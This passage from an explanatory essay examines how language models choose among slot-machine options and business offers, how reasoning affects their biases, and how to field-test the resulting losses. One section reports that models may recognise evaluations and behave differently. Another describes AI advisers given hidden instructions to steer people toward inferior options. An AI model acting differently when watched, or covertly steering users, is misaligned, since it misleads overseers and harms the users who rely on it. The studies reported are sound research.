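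The researchers split each player's shortfall into a part due to poor presses and a part due to poor use of the results. In the eight models they tested both with and without extended reasoning, it reduced the part due to poor use of the results by 10.9 percentage points and the part due to poor presses by only 3.0. Every model chose its presses less well than people did, though for one model the difference could be due to chance. The best press in this game is always the available button that looks most likely so far, so the models' worse choices don't show that they explored too little. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen.

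Slot-machine tasks with full feedback require only the second skill, so they may exaggerate the bias of a model that is allowed to reason. Tasks with partial feedback require both skills.

The results may not hold for current models, because Hayes and colleagues ran their transfer tests on models released in early 2024 or before. However, the most capable model they tested had the strongest bias, so newer models won't necessarily be less biased just because they are more capable.

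Evidence from other kinds of bias isn't encouraging either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 short management cases covering six biases known from people, such as anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Each case had a neutral version and one with a feature that shouldn't matter, and the model answered on a numbered scale. The score was

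*s* = *k* × (average answer with the feature − average answer without it) / (number of scale points − 1),

where *k* is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually show. The size of the score, ignoring its sign, measures how much the feature affected the answer.

Kraishan found no evidence that reasoning models are less biased than similar models without reasoning. The reasoning models scored .031 higher on that measure, a difference small enough to be chance, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias in any model.

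Unlike bandit tasks, however, these tasks gave the models no record of outcomes to learn from and no averages to calculate. Reasoning should help most with calculating averages. In the gambles that Ge and colleagues used, which included lists of payoffs, the leading reasoning models stayed close to the ideal. The range of reasoning was also narrow, because GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens on average whenever its reasoning was on, whatever limit Kraishan requested.

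The score may also count some good choices as bias. The largest average shift was in the cases on loss aversion, where the models moved in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan notes that a chooser who maximizes expected value would do the same, so a model that calculates better could be scored as more biased.

### Why ordinary records may be harder

A low loss on the slot-machine tasks doesn't guarantee a low loss on a company's records, because the tasks leave out several difficulties. The machines are labeled with letters, which carry no associations, whereas misleading names alone were enough to ruin some models' choices in the clothing task. The models also see the results of every option, the record has at most 60 rounds, and the payoffs don't drift. A company's record may be long and full of gaps, with product names that carry associations and sales that change with the season.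 Some of these features can help a model, as the H&M sales data showed, because names and dates are also information.

Business reports are also full of comparisons, such as a shirt being the region's best seller or selling 12% more than the product it replaced. In the slot-machine tasks, adding comparisons to the record strengthened the models' preference for old winners.

The harm depends on what the report compares each result with. Take the $18 and $21 machines again:

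| Comparison | $18 machine | $21 machine | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its own partner | +$3 | −$3 | $18 machine |
| With the average of all eight machines, $25.50 | −$7.50 | −$4.50 | $21 machine |

Subtracting the same number from every result can't change their order. A report that compares every shop's sales with the company average therefore ranks the shops the same way their raw sales would, but it can still mislead if the shops differ, for example if one is in a village and another is in a city.

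Tests may also understate the harm because one model may serve thousands of firms, which could then make the same errors. Shared errors don't by themselves raise the average loss, but they make the total loss vary more. If 1,000 firms each have a 20% chance of losing $10,000, the expected total is $2 million whether they lose together or separately. With separate errors, the total will almost certainly be near $2 million, while a shared error costs either nothing or $10 million. A shared error may also leave nobody with results for the option that every firm passed over, as with employers that share a hiring program. An experiment that runs one model thirty times and reports the average loss per choice measures neither effect.

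### Recognising a test

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are in an experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knows when it is being evaluated. Anthropic says it can't confidently rule out subtler forms of this awareness in its own safety tests, and that a simulated deployment never copies a real one perfectly.

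A prompt about slot machines A to H, with a neat list of dollar amounts, is easy to recognise as an experiment. A model that recognises it might calculate more carefully than it would when choosing for a shop, so the test would understate the harm. The model might also imitate the people in such experiments, whose errors its training text describes, and the harm would then be overstated. It has no obvious reason to hide a preference for the $18 machine, as it would have to hide bad behaviour in a safety test. Test recognition therefore makes the results less certain without clearly biasing them in either direction. Experimenters could check for this effect by presenting the same numbers as an ordinary sales report and comparing the choices.

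### When people follow the model's lean

The slot-machine studies include no human reviewer. They would overstate the harm if staff usually corrected a model's mistakes, but a recent trial gives reason to doubt that they do.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) described an experiment with 50 professional analysts. They worked with its coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate a farm advice programme for a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to extend or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the decisions they faced:

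| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in level | Compare changes over time |
| Farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Extend it |

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

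In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a coin toss determined which option the agent favoured. On the first four decisions, analysts chose that option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. An option's share was therefore 72 points higher when the agent favoured it (86%) than when it did not (14%). Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them. The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had a much smaller effect, which could be chance. But its leans on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A reviewer who checked only the recommendation would have missed most of the influence.

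When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

None of this shows that the agent made their work worse. Both options in each decision were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, against 55% of those done without it. (The registration of the analysis plan also came late, after the first 17 analysts had started.)

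Unlike these decisions, the choice between the $18 machine and the $21 one has a right answer, which a reviewer could find by averaging, so expertise may be more useful there. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less of it. In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

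People can follow advice towards a worse option too. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 participants consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an option designed to be inferior. These advisers moved preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, and more than three quarters of participants still called them helpful. Unlike these advisers, a model with a relative value bias is not trying to mislead, but it can defend its choice by pointing out, truthfully and persuasively, that the $18 machine won every round it played.

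### A field test

A company could measure whether the resulting loss is large or small. The loss formula in the previous section depends on how often a bias points the wrong way. In an artificial test, the experimenter sets that frequency by planting the conflict pairs, whereas a field test would take it from real records.

Suppose a chain of 100 similar shops picks an offer for each shop every day. A program gives the shop's actual record, with the usual product names, gaps and comparisons, to both a language model and a simple algorithm, such as the upper-confidence-bound rule with an adjustment for each shop's normal sales. Both choose from the same offers. If they agree, the shop runs that offer. If they disagree, a coin toss decides whose choice the shop runs, and the program records the profit. Then

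loss per day = (share of days on which they disagree) × (average profit from the algorithm's choices − average profit from the model's choices on those days).

A negative result would mean that the model did better. The coin toss also solves the village-and-city problem, because it compares the two choices under the same conditions instead of using averages from different shops.

Tossing the coin only when the model and the algorithm disagree makes the test much shorter. Suppose the model's choices lose an average of 0.25 orders a day, a little under 2% of the normal 14, and daily orders have a standard deviation of 4. A test that randomly assigned every shop-day to the model or the algorithm would need about 8,000 shop-days for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If the two disagree on one day in five, the average loss on those days is 1.25 orders. About 320 disagreements would then give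 the same chance of detection, and the 100 shops would produce them in 16 days.

This version can't measure the profit lost when the model settles too early on one offer, because the algorithm's choices keep adding results that the model would never have collected. To measure that loss, the company has to assign whole shops to the model or the algorithm for several months and let each shop build its own record. Some of the model's shops may settle on the best offer and others on a poor one, so the company needs many shops and should report the spread of their profits as well as the average. In a third group of shops, the company could use the same model but ask it to estimate each offer's orders before choosing. If that group earns more than the model's other shops, part of the loss comes from how the model uses its record, and the company can reduce it by changing the prompt.

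If managers normally approve the model's choices, the test should include managers. In a random half of the decisions, the manager would write down a choice before seeing the model's. Comparing profits between the two halves would show whether this helps. Asking for the user's view first is also one of the remedies Anthropic's researchers suggest, according to IT之家.

The harm has to be measured by profit after discounts and refunds, because shop managers might be just as content with a model that was losing them money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* is a partial precedent. It was a market in which AI agents traded goods for participants without consulting them, and in two of its four runs, each participant's agent used a randomly assigned model, either a stronger or a weaker one. The people with weaker agents got worse prices, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*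 reports that they rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for the others. Of 28 people who had used both models, 11 preferred the run with the weaker one.
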